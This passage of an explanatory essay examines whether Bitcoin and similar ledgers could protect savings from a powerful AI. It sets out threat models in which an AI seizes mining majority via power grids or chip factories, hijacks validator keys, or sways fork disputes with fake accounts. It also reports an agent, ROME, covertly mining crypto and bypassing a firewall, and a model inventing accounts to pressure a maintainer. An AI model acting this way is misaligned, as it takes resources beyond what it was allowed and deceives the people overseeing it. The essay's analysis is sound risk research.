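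A majority can also block Alice's payments, but only by rejecting every block that contains them, which everyone can see. If miners with 90 per cent of the mining power just left her payment out of their own blocks and still accepted other miners' blocks, another miner would include it after about 100 minutes on average.

No amount of mining lets the attacker spend Alice's coins. Every computer on the network rejects a block with a wrong signature, however much work went into it, and mining doesn't help anyone find *k*.

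Old payments are also hard to undo. An attacker with twice the computing power of all the other miners would need a year to replace the last year of blocks, and one with 1.2 times their power would need five years. If the attacker undid Alice's yearly move to new keys, her coins would return to her old address, so she should keep the old keys for a while after each move.

### What Ethereum's thresholds mean

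Ethereum replaced mining with staking in 2022. Validators lock up ether and vote on blocks, with votes in proportion to their stake. A block becomes final, usually after about a quarter of an hour, once validators with two-thirds of the stake have signed votes for it. What an attacker can do depends on his share:

- With more than one-third, he can stop blocks from becoming final by refusing to vote. The network then gradually reduces his stake until the others have two-thirds again.
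- With more than half, he can leave out Alice's payments and replace blocks that aren't yet final.
- With two-thirds, he can make blocks final by himself.

To make two contradictory histories final, an attacker needs two-thirds of the votes for each. Two groups of two-thirds must overlap by at least one-third, so validators with at least a third of the stake must have signed both. Their signatures prove that they voted for both histories, and the network can destroy their ether, a penalty called slashing.

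Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024), in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, prove that a system of this kind can punish an attacker without harming honest users if the attacker holds less than two-thirds of the stake and messages arrive within a known time. Bitcoin can't do this because the ledger can't control an attacker's machines.

The condition about messages matters if an AI controls internet links. Suppose honest validators are split into two equal groups that can't communicate with each other, and an attacker with the remaining third can communicate with both. The attacker votes for one history with the first group and another with the second. Each group sees two-thirds support for its history and considers it final. If the attacker can keep the groups from communicating for long enough, it can withdraw its stake before anyone compares the votes.

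### What an attack costs

Budish (2024), in *Trust at Scale*, argues that Bitcoin's protection against a majority is very expensive for the amount it protects. Anyone can start mining, so competition pushes miners' spending up to roughly what they earn. If *N* machines each cost *c* to run for ten minutes, and a block pays *p*, then

*Nc* = *p*

An attacker who runs *A* times the honest miners' power for the time of *t* blocks spends *AtNc*, which equals *Atp*. He loses money only if that is more than *V*, the value of what he can steal:

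*Atp* > *V*

In early December 2026 a block paid 3.125 new bitcoin, worth about $160,000, plus fees. Running 1.2 times the honest miners' computing power for a day would therefore cost about $28 million. An attacker able to double-spend $1.47 billion, the value of the bitcoin taken from Binance, would gain far more than that. To deter such an attacker through running costs alone, each block would have to pay about $8.5 million, which users would have to fund through fees or new coins.

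The attacker's net cost could be even lower, because he collects the rewards for the blocks in his own chain. Budish shows that under ideal conditions for him, these rewards cover all his costs.

Budish compares this with protecting a bank. A robber has to get past the guards and also risks arrest and prison. One police force can protect many banks, and the threat of prison deters would-be robbers without anyone having to lock them up. Bitcoin has only the equivalent of the guards, so it has to pay for more of them as the value it protects grows.

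Nobody has carried out such an attack on Bitcoin, probably because mining machines can only compute one hash function. If an attack made bitcoin's price collapse, the attacker's machines would lose their value too. Budish calculates that including this loss makes an attack 1,000 to 10,000 times more expensive.

Farokhnia and Goharshady estimated the cost of obtaining a majority of bitcoin's mining power at about $6.77 billion in 2024, according to *The Gaslit Asset Class* (2025), a talk by the retired engineer David Rosenthal. Rosenthal doubts that anyone could buy enough mining machines, because one Chinese company, Bitmain, dominates their manufacture. But an attacker who got them could profit from the resulting collapse in bitcoin's price by betting against it beforehand in the futures market.

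An attacker on Ethereum has to buy coins. Holders had staked about 35 million ether in late 2025. An outsider would need to stake another 17.5 million to hold one-third of the new staked total. That would cost $38 billion at the price just after the Binance theft, not counting the effect of the purchases on the price. Reaching two-thirds would take 70 million, more than half of all the ether in existence.

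### If the attacker already controls the machines

These estimates assume an attacker who pays for equipment and minds losing it. A powerful AI might do neither.

AI data centres are almost useless for mining bitcoin. A good graphics card computes perhaps 10 billion of Bitcoin's hashes a second, so a centre with 300,000 cards would compute 3 × 10¹⁵. Budish puts the miners' combined average at about 2 × 10²⁰ a second over several years, and they have added machines since, so the centre would have less than a sixty-thousandth of their computing power.

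Chip factories would be much more useful to an AI. If it controlled them, it could make mining chips at cost and keep them, and outsiders might not notice until its blocks appeared on the ledger.

An AI that controlled the electricity supply could spend even less to gain a majority of mining power, because the amount it needs depends on how many honest miners are running. If it cut off electricity to four-fifths of them, it would need only slightly more than one-fifth of the original mining power to outpace the rest. People would notice, because the remaining miners would find a block only about every 50 minutes, but they couldn't stop the attack without electricity.

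Cloud computing is a weak point for Ethereum. A validator has to vote every few minutes, so its voting key stays online. An AI that ran or broke into the main cloud companies could copy voting keys and vote with other people's stake. It couldn't withdraw their ether if they kept the separate withdrawal keys elsewhere. But if it voted for two conflicting histories, the penalty, called slashing, would destroy the owners' ether and cost the AI nothing.

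Budish's argument also relies on the attacker wanting bitcoin to keep its value. Most thieves do, because they hope to sell what they steal. A dominant AI that wanted to stop people from paying each other would welcome a collapse, so the specialised machines that deter a thief wouldn't deter it.

### Pools, maintainers and internet companies

Thousands of people own mining machines, but most join pools, which share out the rewards so that each miner gets a steady income. The pool usually chooses which payments go into a block. In June 2014 one pool, GHash, reached 51 per cent of Bitcoin's mining power. *The Gaslit Asset Class* quotes research that found a small group of pools had 86 per cent of that power by March 2021, and that all but one of them had known links to Bitmain.

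Miners can leave a pool that misbehaves, which limits the pool's power, but an attacker can pay them to join. In 2025, a company called Qubic offered miners extra rewards to join its pool while it tried to gain a majority of Monero's mining power. An independent AI with stolen money could do the same without owning any mining machines.

Control of the software is even more concentrated. Most Bitcoin nodes (the computers that check payments and blocks) run one program, Bitcoin Core, and a handful of maintainers decide which changes go into it. They can't make anyone install an update, but few users can judge what an update does.

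Users rely heavily on the maintainers, as one repair shows. In November 2024 Cory Fields of MIT reported a serious memory flaw in Bitcoin Core, and four days later Pieter Wuille proposed a fix titled "Improve parallel script validation error debug logging". The title hid the fix's purpose from attackers, as The Block's *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high severity memory bug months before public disclosure* (2026) explains. This was responsible, and other developers reviewed the code. But someone who had gained a maintainer's trust, or stolen a maintainer's account, could try to hide a harmful change in the same way.

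Ethereum has several client programs, written by separate teams, so a mistake in one need not stop the others. This protection would fail if validators with two-thirds of the stake used the same faulty program, because they could make a bad block final. The Ethereum Foundation's *Trillion Dollar Security Project* lists other places where control is concentrated, including large staking companies, a few cloud hosts, and the services through which most wallets reach the ledger.

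Those services can block Alice more easily than miners can, but she can often bypass them. Her payment is a short message that needs to reach only one willing miner or validator. If her usual service refuses it, she can run her own node, use another service, or send the signed message to a friend abroad. An AI would have to control most of the world's internet links to block all these routes.

### Client flaws that AI has found

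A signature protects coins only if the network's software checks it properly. In February 2026 an AI tool called Apex found a bug in a planned XRP Ledger feature that would have let thieves spend other people's money without their keys. The feature bundled several payments and checked a list of signers for the whole bundle. When the software reached a signer with a brand-new account, it accepted the whole list without checking the remaining signers. A thief could have put his own new account first and a forged approval from the victim second, and the software would not have checked the forgery. XRPL Labs' *Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (2026) says validators blocked the feature before it went live.

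On 29 May, the researcher Taylor Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8, released the day before, to find a flaw in the live code of the privacy currency Zcash that human reviewers had missed for four years. It would have let an attacker create unlimited coins, which could make Alice's coins worth much less without taking them. Zcash's price fell by about half after the disclosure, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto Token's 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat*. Schneier (2026), in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed*, wrote that nobody could know whether anyone had exploited the flaw, because the affected payments are private. Zcash's founder thought it unlikely.

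The AI-found flaws in Bitcoin's main program were less serious. None of those below would have let anyone take or create bitcoin.

| Software | When found or disclosed | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| XRP Ledger, planned feature | February 2026 | Spend from other people's accounts |
| Zcash | May 2026 | Create unlimited coins |
| Networking code used by Ethereum clients | By July 2026 | Crash a client remotely |
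| Bitcoin Core, three flaws | October 2026 | Crash some nodes or exhaust their memory |
| Bitcoin Core | Reported July, disclosed November 2026 | Stall a node for over 12 seconds per message |

The remote crash in Bitcoin Core affected Windows, macOS and BSD, according to BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin-Schock*. Many servers run Linux, so it probably couldn't have stopped most miners. A worse flaw of this kind, like a power cut, could give an attacker with a minority of mining power a majority by taking honest miners offline all at once. The stalling flaw could leave miners working on an outdated chain, according to UA.News' *Bitcoin Core fixes AI-discovered node-stalling vulnerability*.

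The stalling flaw was also easy to find. An AI scan reported it in July, and a developer found it independently in August, according to BTC-ECHO's *Leicht auffindbar*. Bitcoin Core used to keep some flaws secret for up to a year while people updated. Since 22 October it has fixed and published easily found ones much sooner, because attackers can probably find them too. Node owners now have less time to update before the details become public.

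Counts of AI-found flaws can exaggerate the danger. Volunteers using AI reported 4,962 possible flaws in 390 Bitcoin-related projects in little more than a day, according to the blog post *The End of Long Embargoes*. Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, describes similar searches of Ethereum's code, where most reported flaws were wrong, duplicated or irrelevant. His team counts a flaw only if someone else can reproduce it on the real software, and almost nothing reported in mature, heavily checked code passes that test.

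### Splitting the ledger

If an attacker gains control of a ledger, its users can fork it by switching to software with different rules, creating a separate version that the attacker doesn't control. Both versions share the same history up to the split, so anyone who held coins at that point has them on both.

The attack on The DAO in 2016 led to the best-known fork. The thief moved about 3.6 million ether but, under the contract's rules, could not withdraw it for about a month. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote software that moved the ether to a refund contract, and most users and miners adopted it that July. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, a large majority supported the change, but the voters held only about 5% of all ether. Some users rejected the fork and continued the original ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, where the thief kept the coins.

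That rescue was unusually easy because the stolen ether was still in a known place. The Binance thieves began trading the stolen coins within minutes, so a fork that reversed the theft would also have taken coins from innocent buyers. If Bitcoin's users ever freeze old coins that haven't moved to new signatures, they will face a similar argument about whether a majority may change who can spend which coins.

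If an attacker gained a majority of Bitcoin's mining power, users could escape its control by changing the hash function, which Budish and colleagues call the "nuclear option". The change would make every existing mining machine worthless, ruining honest miners along with the attacker. It could backfire against an AI with large data centres. Until someone built machines for the new function, people would have to mine with general-purpose computers, and the AI would have more of those than anyone else.

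Ethereum's users could instead adopt software that deletes the attacker's stake. They would first have to agree on whose stake to delete, and the *Trillion Dollar Security Project* reports that no established process exists for this.

The ledger often can't show people which version of its history is honest. Budish and colleagues imagine two groups with equal resources, each of which has built a history as if it had never heard from the other. Somebody who arrives later can't tell from the records which group was honest. People therefore have to ask developers, exchanges and each other, and an AI can interfere with those conversations. It could clone a developer's voice, fill forums with invented users, run thousands of nodes that appear to support one side, or publish a "rescue" version of the software that steals keys. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 invented accounts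 to pressure a software maintainer.

Even if the AI didn't win the argument, keeping people divided would leave each side with fewer miners or less stake, and exchanges might stop accepting both. Alice holds her coins on both sides, so she can best protect herself by not moving them until the dispute is over, but someone who has to pay rent that week can't wait. Merchants and exchanges could make such attacks less effective by agreeing beforehand on how to verify developers' announcements, preferably in person.

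### Money that a company can freeze

Stablecoin issuers can reverse a theft without a fork. About half of what the thieves took from Binance was in stablecoins, and issuers froze most of those. Tether froze nearly $1.57 billion, Circle more than $800 million and Ripple about $200 million, according to Financial Express. Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves* reported that Binance later counted about $2.85 billion frozen or intercepted, 45 per cent of the total stolen.

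TRM Labs estimated that about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether remained out of reach. Cyprus Mail quoted Patrick Tan of the analysis firm ChainArgos as saying that "no company can freeze either one". Exchanges can refuse coins they recognise as stolen, but the thieves can look for other exchanges that will accept them. CryptoPotato's *WLFI Returns 27.8M Frozen USD1 to Binance From Hacker Wallet* (2026) reports that researchers traced more than $600 million of the stolen assets through THORChain, a service for swapping coins between ledgers, and $342 million through a service that mixes different people's bitcoin.

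Freezing money doesn't return it to its owner. Mint's *US Details $2.7 Billion Freeze After North Korea's Binance Hack* reports that the US Justice Department obtained court permission to seize or restrain $1.2 billion of the frozen funds. Binance got a $6.5 billion worldwide freezing order from an Abu Dhabi court, partly because some companies won't return funds without a court order, according to The Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

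The first money came back in December, when an administrator of the stablecoin USD1 moved $27.8 million out of the thieves' wallet without their key, and Binance confirmed receiving the funds (Jeong, *Binance claws back first slice of $6.3 billion it lost*). Tether instead issues replacement tokens to victims, and says it has returned about $1.2 billion this way over the years (The Paypers, *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, 2026).

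An issuer could use the same functions against an honest owner. In April, months before the theft, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun warned that World Liberty Financial, the company behind USD1, could freeze or destroy its users' tokens at any time. Issuers also act for governments. In 2026, Tether cooperated with the US authorities to freeze nearly $550 million linked to Iran.

If Alice holds stablecoins, an AI can therefore attack either her keys or the issuer's. An independent AI that stole the issuer's administrator keys might freeze or move everyone's tokens in minutes. Unlike bitcoin owners, the victims would still have a claim on the dollars behind the tokens. The issuer could declare the stolen tokens void and issue new ones based on the balances recorded before the attack. That remedy depends on people still running the company, because a dominant AI that controlled the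 issuer could keep the dollars.

### Bitcoin beside bank deposits, gold and land

Other kinds of wealth also differ in who can take them and who can give them back.

| Asset | Who can seize it | Who can freeze it | Who can restore it after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | The bank, a court or government acting through it, or a thief who gets into the account | The bank, often under a court order | The bank, and sometimes a deposit insurer |
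| Stablecoin | Anyone with the owner's keys; for some tokens, the issuer | The issuer | The issuer |
| Bitcoin | Anyone with enough of the owner's keys | No company; a mining majority can block payments while it lasts | Nobody, unless the police get the thief's keys or users adopt a fork |
| Gold | Whoever finds it and can carry it away | A vault company, if it stores the gold | The police, if they find it |
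| Land | Whoever can evict the owner | A court or land registry, which can stop a sale | A court that can enforce its order |

Land is much harder to steal than bitcoin, because an AI-assisted thief can't move it and a forged deed may fail when the owner is still living there. But a government or dominant AI can easily find the land and evict the owner.

Nobody can cancel gold or bitcoin from a distance. In 1933 the US government ordered people to hand in most of their gold for a fixed price, but it couldn't easily find what they had hidden at home. Bitcoin is easier to take across a border, since a key can be a list of words someone has memorized. But gold doesn't need a working network, so its owner can hand it to a seller during a power cut.

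Banks and courts can repair damage that would be permanent on Bitcoin's ledger. If an independent AI forged the sale of Alice's house, for example, a judge could cancel it. But an AI could also use the bank and the court against her, by deceiving their staff or giving them orders.

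## Can the money be reserved for humans when an AI can hold a key too?

A bank has to identify a customer before it opens an account, but Bitcoin has no such step. A program can create an address by picking a random number *k* and computing *K* = *kG*, and it can then spend any coins sent there. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, owning a bitcoin simply means being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the ledger. The signature proves that the payer knew the key, but it doesn't show whether the payer was a person, or whether that person was willing, deceived or coerced.

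The mathematics that keeps an AI from taking Alice's coins protects any key holder, including an AI. If an AI stole bitcoin and kept the key secret, its victims, the police and the company that built it would each need 2¹²⁸ steps to work out the key.

An AI's key is easier to reach than Alice's in one respect, because the AI has to run on a computer and whoever controls that computer can usually copy the key from its memory. The survey therefore distinguishes automation from autonomy. An AI with a wallet can pay without asking anyone, but its operators can still switch it off. Some projects run AIs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a chip designed to hide a program's data even from the machine's owner. The owner could still cut the power, and if the only copy of the key was inside, nobody could ever spend the coins. An independent AI would do better to follow Alice's example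 and spread several keys across machines with different owners.

### What a wallet adds to an AI

In July 2025, Bill Marino of the University of Cambridge and Ari Juels of Cornell Tech argued that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could do new kinds of harm if they had cryptocurrency. Their paper, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, attributes three harms to four properties of cryptocurrency.

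| Property | What it would let an AI do | Name of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| No bank or government controls payments | Go on paying for something harmful after people notice | Autonomy |
| Nobody can reverse a payment or delete a contract | Cause losses that nobody can undo | Autonomy |
| Addresses carry no names | Hide which AI is responsible, or that an AI is involved | Anonymity |
| Smart contracts pay without either side trusting the other | Hire people who would never rely on its promise to pay | Automaticity |

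In the paper's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract can keep collecting money after somebody shuts down the AI, and investigators may never learn which AI wrote it. The agent could also use the proceeds to offer a reward for a crime through a second contract that pays automatically.

That last step is the weakest, because a contract can't observe a crime and has to rely on an outside source of information, which people can corrupt or shut down. Marino and Juels also acknowledge that police can sometimes identify a payer when coins pass through an exchange, and that Ethereum's users have reversed a theft. Their point about irreversible losses is much stronger. The thefts of 2025 and 2026 caused such losses even though no AI held the money.

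They recommend testing agents for harmful uses of cryptocurrency before giving them any, and checking whether other agents can obtain it without being asked to. Developers should set spending limits, require a second signature (perhaps from another, trusted AI) and build an off switch into any contract an agent writes. Exchanges and wallet companies should look for payment patterns typical of agents. Stablecoin issuers could ask for evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check, when a payment looks unusual.

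Most of this depends on a cooperative developer or on a company that can block the money. It would do little about an AI that already held bitcoin and ran on computers it had rented. Renting the computers may be harder than holding the bitcoin. In a 2025 test, AI models could do many of the tasks needed to copy themselves onto outside computers, but had particular trouble with identity checks. A seller who accepts coins without checking identity removes that obstacle.

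### Two AIs that reportedly made money

The best-known AI owner of cryptocurrency is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media. In 2024 it received a wallet containing GOAT, a token that began as a joke. After people told Truth Terminal about GOAT, it started promoting the token, and the value of its holding rose to more than $1 million.

Truth Terminal wrote the posts, but people created the token, supplied the wallet and bought enough GOAT to push up the price. The million was also a paper value, since selling a large holding of such a token usually lowers its price. The case is better evidence that an AI can attract money than that it can manage or protect it.

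An Alibaba team trained ROME, an AI agent, to write and run code, and nobody gave it a wallet. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected an intruder or a wrong setting, but the alerts kept coming back. When the team compared the alert times with the training logs, each burst matched an episode in which ROME was running code.

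ROME diverted graphics processors from its own training to mine cryptocurrency. It also opened a type of connection that can get around a firewall, linking an Alibaba machine to an outside address. It was not prompted to do either, and neither was necessary for its tasks. Its developers had trained it by trial and error and given it tools to run code on machines that could reach the internet.

The team reported no coin, payout address or sum, so it is unclear whether ROME earned anything or could have spent it. It was presumably not mining bitcoin, because graphics processors are almost useless for that. The agent may have been pursuing money as a means to something else, or repeating commands common in public code. Either way, it took its owners' computing power without being told to, which is more worrying than a chatbot promoting a token someone has given it.

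### How much do AIs spend?

The clearest record of payments by AI agents comes from x402, a system for paying over the web. A program requests data from a server, the server replies with a price, and the program signs a payment. An intermediary then records the payment on a ledger and covers the fee.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million of these payments, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days on a ledger called Base. In at least 21 per cent of them, the payer paid itself or the money moved in a closed loop. Another 64 per cent stayed within groups of linked addresses. The researchers could trace only about $188,000 to services they could name, though as much as $20.3 million may have been genuine. Since the intermediaries cover the fees, inflating the count costs a payer almost nothing.

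Even a genuine payment may not come from an AI, because an ordinary script leaves the same record. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) examined $52.7 million of x402 payments made on three ledgers since May 2025. He removed those that didn't look like real trade, which left $25.6 million, and estimated that AI agents had made between 0.6 and 7.5 per cent of that, or $150,000 to $1.9 million in about sixteen months. He may have missed some simple agents, because he treated any address that always paid the same price as a script.

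Other totals depend on similar choices. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts the x402 total at $15 million after adjustments. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) cites an estimate of $73 million in agent payments over a year, about 1/200,000 of what Visa processes annually.

Thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance in one evening in October 2026, about 120 times Hodge's x402 total. If an AI acquires a large fortune in the next few years, it will more likely do so by theft than by selling data for a few cents at a time.

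By value, 99.6 per cent of x402 payments are in USDC, a stablecoin that its issuer can freeze. For now, people can therefore freeze most of the money that agents are known to use. An AI that expected a freeze could exchange its USDC for bitcoin.

### Proof that a payer is human

Sellers, token issuers or a whole ledger could insist that each payment come with proof of a human. The largest project of this kind is World ID, from World, a company co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. Biometric Update's *World ID, Dock deconstruct decentralized identity model for age of bots* explains how it works:

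1. A spherical device called the Orb scans a person's irises and converts the pattern into a code.
2. The system splits the code among several computers, which check together whether the same code has appeared before.
3. If it hasn't, the person gets a credential.
4. The credential can then prove to a website that its holder is one of the registered people, without revealing which one.

Close to 18 million people had registered for World ID by April 2026, according to MPost's *Introducing The New World ID*. That is about 0.2 per cent of humanity, so a currency that required it today would exclude nearly everyone. In October World announced a service that lets banks identify AI agents using proofs from the people who delegate tasks to them, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman’s biometric startup to help banks verify AI agents*.

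An Ethereum contract could demand such a proof with every payment, while Bitcoin would need new rules to do so. But the network's computers would still check only numbers, so an AI that controlled Alice's phone might be able to send both her signature and her proof. World can ask for a new scan with the phone's camera, which makes it harder to sell a credential outright because the seller has to be there for each check. The scan doesn't show whether someone is paying or threatening the person being scanned.

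Hiring people to approve an AI's payments would also be cheap. At $5 an hour and one approval a minute, each approval would cost about 8 cents. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 11.64 million x402 payments worth $639,049 in 30 days, an average of about 5 cents each. Requiring human approval would therefore mostly stop small, harmless payments, because 8 cents is more than the average payment but negligible to an AI moving a stolen million dollars.

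A limit per person would be more effective, since World ID is designed to register each human only once. If nobody could spend more than $10,000 a month, an AI would need 100,000 accomplices to spend $1 billion a month, but the same limit would stop Alice from buying a house.

Whoever runs the registration also gains power over everyone who depends on it. If a ledger required World's proof, the company could stop Alice from spending by refusing or cancelling her credential, a kind of control Bitcoin was supposed to remove. A thief who broke into the registration system might be able to register people who don't exist. World argues in a white paper that without such proof, power will go to whoever runs the most bots. Biometric Update's *Are we human or are we agents* is sceptical of World's claim to give control back to individuals, and notes that regulators have often objected to how the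 company collects iris scans.

World's argument is convincing for voting or handing out benefits, where each person should count once, but less so for money, because people hold unequal amounts and an AI may need only one rich accomplice.

An identity-bound wallet is tied to a person's name instead of an anonymous proof. A bank, exchange or government checks her documents and adds her wallet address to a list, and the token's contract rejects payments involving any address not on the list. Criminals already pay people to open bank accounts for them, and an AI could do the same or work through a company with a human director. These accomplices would probably charge more than anonymous ones, since the police would know whom to question. The list also puts Alice at risk, because its keeper can block her payments and a leak would tell kidnappers where to find her.

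Developers have tried the reverse, a public register where agents identify themselves. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 entries across 26 ledgers in August 2026. Registration can help an honest agent build a reputation, but it is voluntary, so an AI can stay hidden by not registering.

People can require a human co-signer without a central issuer. Alice can set up her coins so that they move only if her daughter also signs. Her daughter can then block any transfer, but anyone who wants the coins has a reason to bribe, deceive or threaten her. This arrangement also protects only Alice's coins. An AI can still create its own address that needs no human signature, and Bitcoin's computers will treat it like any other address.

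### Letting an assistant manage the wallet

If Alice asks an AI to look after her coins, it may not have to take them. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) describes arrangements in which an assistant can only read balances, can prepare payments for its owner to sign, can make payments within set permissions, or can sign any transaction.

Alice should be very reluctant to give an AI assistant her private key, because she can't take the key back. On Ethereum, she could instead keep money in a contract that lets the assistant use its own key to spend within limits, for example up to $100 per payment and $500 a week, and only with sellers on a list. She could cancel this permission at any time. Bitcoin's rules don't include spending limits, so the simplest equivalent is a separate wallet that she refills with $500 a week.

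The spending limit has to be somewhere the assistant can't change it. If Alice only tells the assistant not to spend more than $500, an attacker can try to override her with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a web page or invoice that the AI follows as if it came from her. Jin and colleagues sorted 377 problems reported by developers of such systems and found that missing security controls were the most common. Projects that fixed authorisation failures separated the signing key from the AI or added permission checks and confirmations. Only a little over half of all the reported problems received a substantive response.

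A limit can also measure the wrong thing. One that counts only payments to other people still lets the assistant lose everything by exchanging Alice's coins for a worthless token. If the limit counts only amounts, it may miss a signature that hands over control of the wallet itself, as happened at both Bybit and Binance.

An assistant that wastes $500 a week costs Alice $26,000 a year. If a million people use the same assistant with the same limit, one flaw could cost them $500 million in the first week without any wallet exceeding its limit. Companies could suspend an assistant that suddenly spends much faster than usual, but a patient thief would stay below the threshold. Hodge points out that agents make huge numbers of tiny payments, so alarms designed for human spending don't suit them.

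Alice could insist on approving each payment herself. If the assistant asks 30 times a day and one request in a thousand is bad, she will see a bad one about once a month, and by then she may no longer be reading the requests. Marino and Juels warn that an AI might deliberately exploit this habit. She might also see only the assistant's own description of the payment, which would put her in the position of Bybit's signers. She would do better to require her approval only for large payments and new recipients, and to check those on a separate device.

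It is also unclear who pays for an assistant's mistakes. Ajay Patel, who runs World ID, asks who is liable when someone's bot goes on a shopping spree and the owner reverses the charges. Alice can't reverse a bitcoin payment, so she bears the loss unless the assistant's maker compensates her.

Limits matter less once Alice stops making decisions. Suppose the assistant has managed her money well for five years. She no longer remembers how her five keys work, and when it recommends a new wallet or a different investment, she gets out her devices and signs. She still has every key and nobody has stolen her coins, but the assistant decides where they go, and the ledger looks the same as if she had decided herself.

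People already depend on human financial advisers in this way. But there are many advisers, they disagree with each other, and a client can sue one who cheats. A single AI model might advise millions of people, and its maker could replace it overnight with a version that behaves differently. An independent AI in that position could influence what people do with their money through its advice, without having to break into anything.

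Refusing all help would also be risky. A loyal assistant could notice a forged invoice, remember the yearly move to new keys, or warn Alice within minutes that her devices have a flaw. Many owners would probably lose less money with such an assistant than without one.

Alice can get much of this benefit while keeping her savings out of the assistant's control. She could give it a small spending wallet and let it see her savings but not sign transactions from them, though it would then know how much she has. On Ethereum, she could also let it send the savings to her recovery address but nowhere else. A corrupted assistant could use that permission to interrupt her payments, but not to take the money. She should also make at least one payment a year without its help to check that she still can.

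## Would money that an AI cannot seize still buy anything?

Suppose Alice does everything right, nobody breaks the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects her bitcoin, her co-signers stay loyal, and the network keeps confirming her payments. Her bitcoin is still useful only if someone will trade food, energy, land or computing power for it, and the ledger's proof that she has paid doesn't give anyone a reason to want bitcoin.

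A dominant AI could get the resources it wants by taking over farms, power stations and chip factories, without taking any bitcoin. Alice would have the same balance as before, and the same share of all bitcoin, because the network's rules limit the total to 21 million. But if the people who accept bitcoin had only a tenth as much to sell, her coins would buy roughly a tenth as much.

### Custody is one factor of three

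The value Alice can expect to keep is a product:

value kept = *s* × *a* × *v*

Here *s* is the chance that nobody seizes her coins, *a* is the chance that sellers still accept them in that case, and *v* is what the coins then buy.

Suppose her coins are worth $400,000 today, and she wants to spend them after AIs have taken over most of the economy. She guesses there is a 40 per cent chance that anyone with useful goods will accept bitcoin then, and that if they do, the coins will buy half as much as they do now. The table uses the theft risks from the earlier comparison of a single key with an arrangement that requires three of five keys from separate makers.

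| Arrangement | *s* | *a* | *v* | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 95% | 40% | $200,000 | $76,000 |
| Three of five keys | 99.7% | 40% | $200,000 | $79,760 |
| Theft impossible | 100% | 40% | $200,000 | $80,000 |
| One key, acceptance more likely | 95% | 60% | $200,000 | $114,000 |

Even perfect custody adds only $4,000. Raising the chance of acceptance by just over two percentage points would add as much, but Alice can't do that by buying better devices.

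The same formula favours custody against an ordinary thief next year. Shops and exchanges will almost certainly still take bitcoin, so *a* is close to 1. If the price also stays the same, requiring three of five keys instead of one is worth about $19,000 to her.

The factors also affect each other. An AI strong enough to take Alice's coins by force could probably also take over the businesses that accept them. And a buyer won't pay full price for her coins if he expects them to be stolen later. A break in Bitcoin's cryptography could therefore ruin Alice even if her own public keys were hidden and nobody stole her coins.

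### A third of the value gone, and no theft

Something like this happened in the first week of December 2026, after the warnings that AI had found weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Bitcoin fell by almost 14 per cent on 3 December (Lang, Westbrook and Cooper, *Crypto market value plunges below $2 trillion after big tech encryption warning*). The next day it dropped below $50,000 for the first time since 2024 (The Straits Times, *Bitcoin falls below US$50,000 for first time since 2024*). The latest figures here are from finanzen.at's *Bitcoin erholt sich etwas* (2026).

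| Date | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|
| Record high, October 2025 | Over $126,000 |
| Close on 1 December 2026 | About $59,600 |
| Low on 3 December | About $50,900 |
| 4 December, early evening GMT | $49,581 |
| Low on 5 December | About $40,800 |
| Evening of 6 December | About $46,000 |

Between Tuesday's close and Saturday's low, the roughly 20 million bitcoin in existence lost about $375 billion in value, around 60 times the $6.3 billion that thieves took from Binance in October 2026. By Sunday evening, bitcoin had regained little more than a quarter of the $375 billion. Owners who secured their coins with five keys on three continents lost the same percentage as those who kept coins on an exchange.

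Nobody had shown a working attack. "No system has been broken," Adrian Fritz of the investment firm 21shares said in The Straits Times' *Bitcoin hits two-year low as AI, quantum concerns rattle crypto*. But fear can lower a price without an attack. If buyers start to think a coin has a 10 per cent chance of becoming worthless, they should pay about 10 per cent less for it today.

By that reasoning, a fall of 32 per cent would mean that buyers had added about 32 percentage points to the chance of disaster. That is probably an overestimate, because other things also pushed the price down. Investors expected higher interest rates, and trouble in AI shares was making them sell risky assets. Many traders had also borrowed to bet on a rise. When their deposits no longer covered their losses, exchanges closed the bets, which lowered the price further and forced more sales. Financial Watch's *Bitcoin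 Recovers to $43,500 After Fall Below $41,000* (2026) reports that exchanges closed between $3.5 billion and $3.9 billion of cryptocurrency bets this way in 24 hours. Investors also withdrew a net $1.8 billion from US bitcoin funds over the week.

On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement that left open whether Bitcoin was affected, and it did little to calm buyers. The price rose from about $43,300 to $44,900 within 25 minutes, then fell back to $43,200.

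Throughout the week, anyone who wanted to sell bitcoin could find a buyer. In the formula, *v* fell by a third while *a* stayed close to 1, so the episode is evidence of a fall in price, not of sellers refusing to accept bitcoin. It is still evidence against bitcoin as a refuge from AI, because on 3 December, when investors feared that AI had become too capable, they sold bitcoin and bought traditional safe assets.

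### Would AIs fear being next?

Whether sellers survive a dominant AI, or a society of powerful AIs, depends on whether AIs respect property. Guive Assadi, who works at a company that sells training environments to AI labs, thinks they would if people gave them property of their own.

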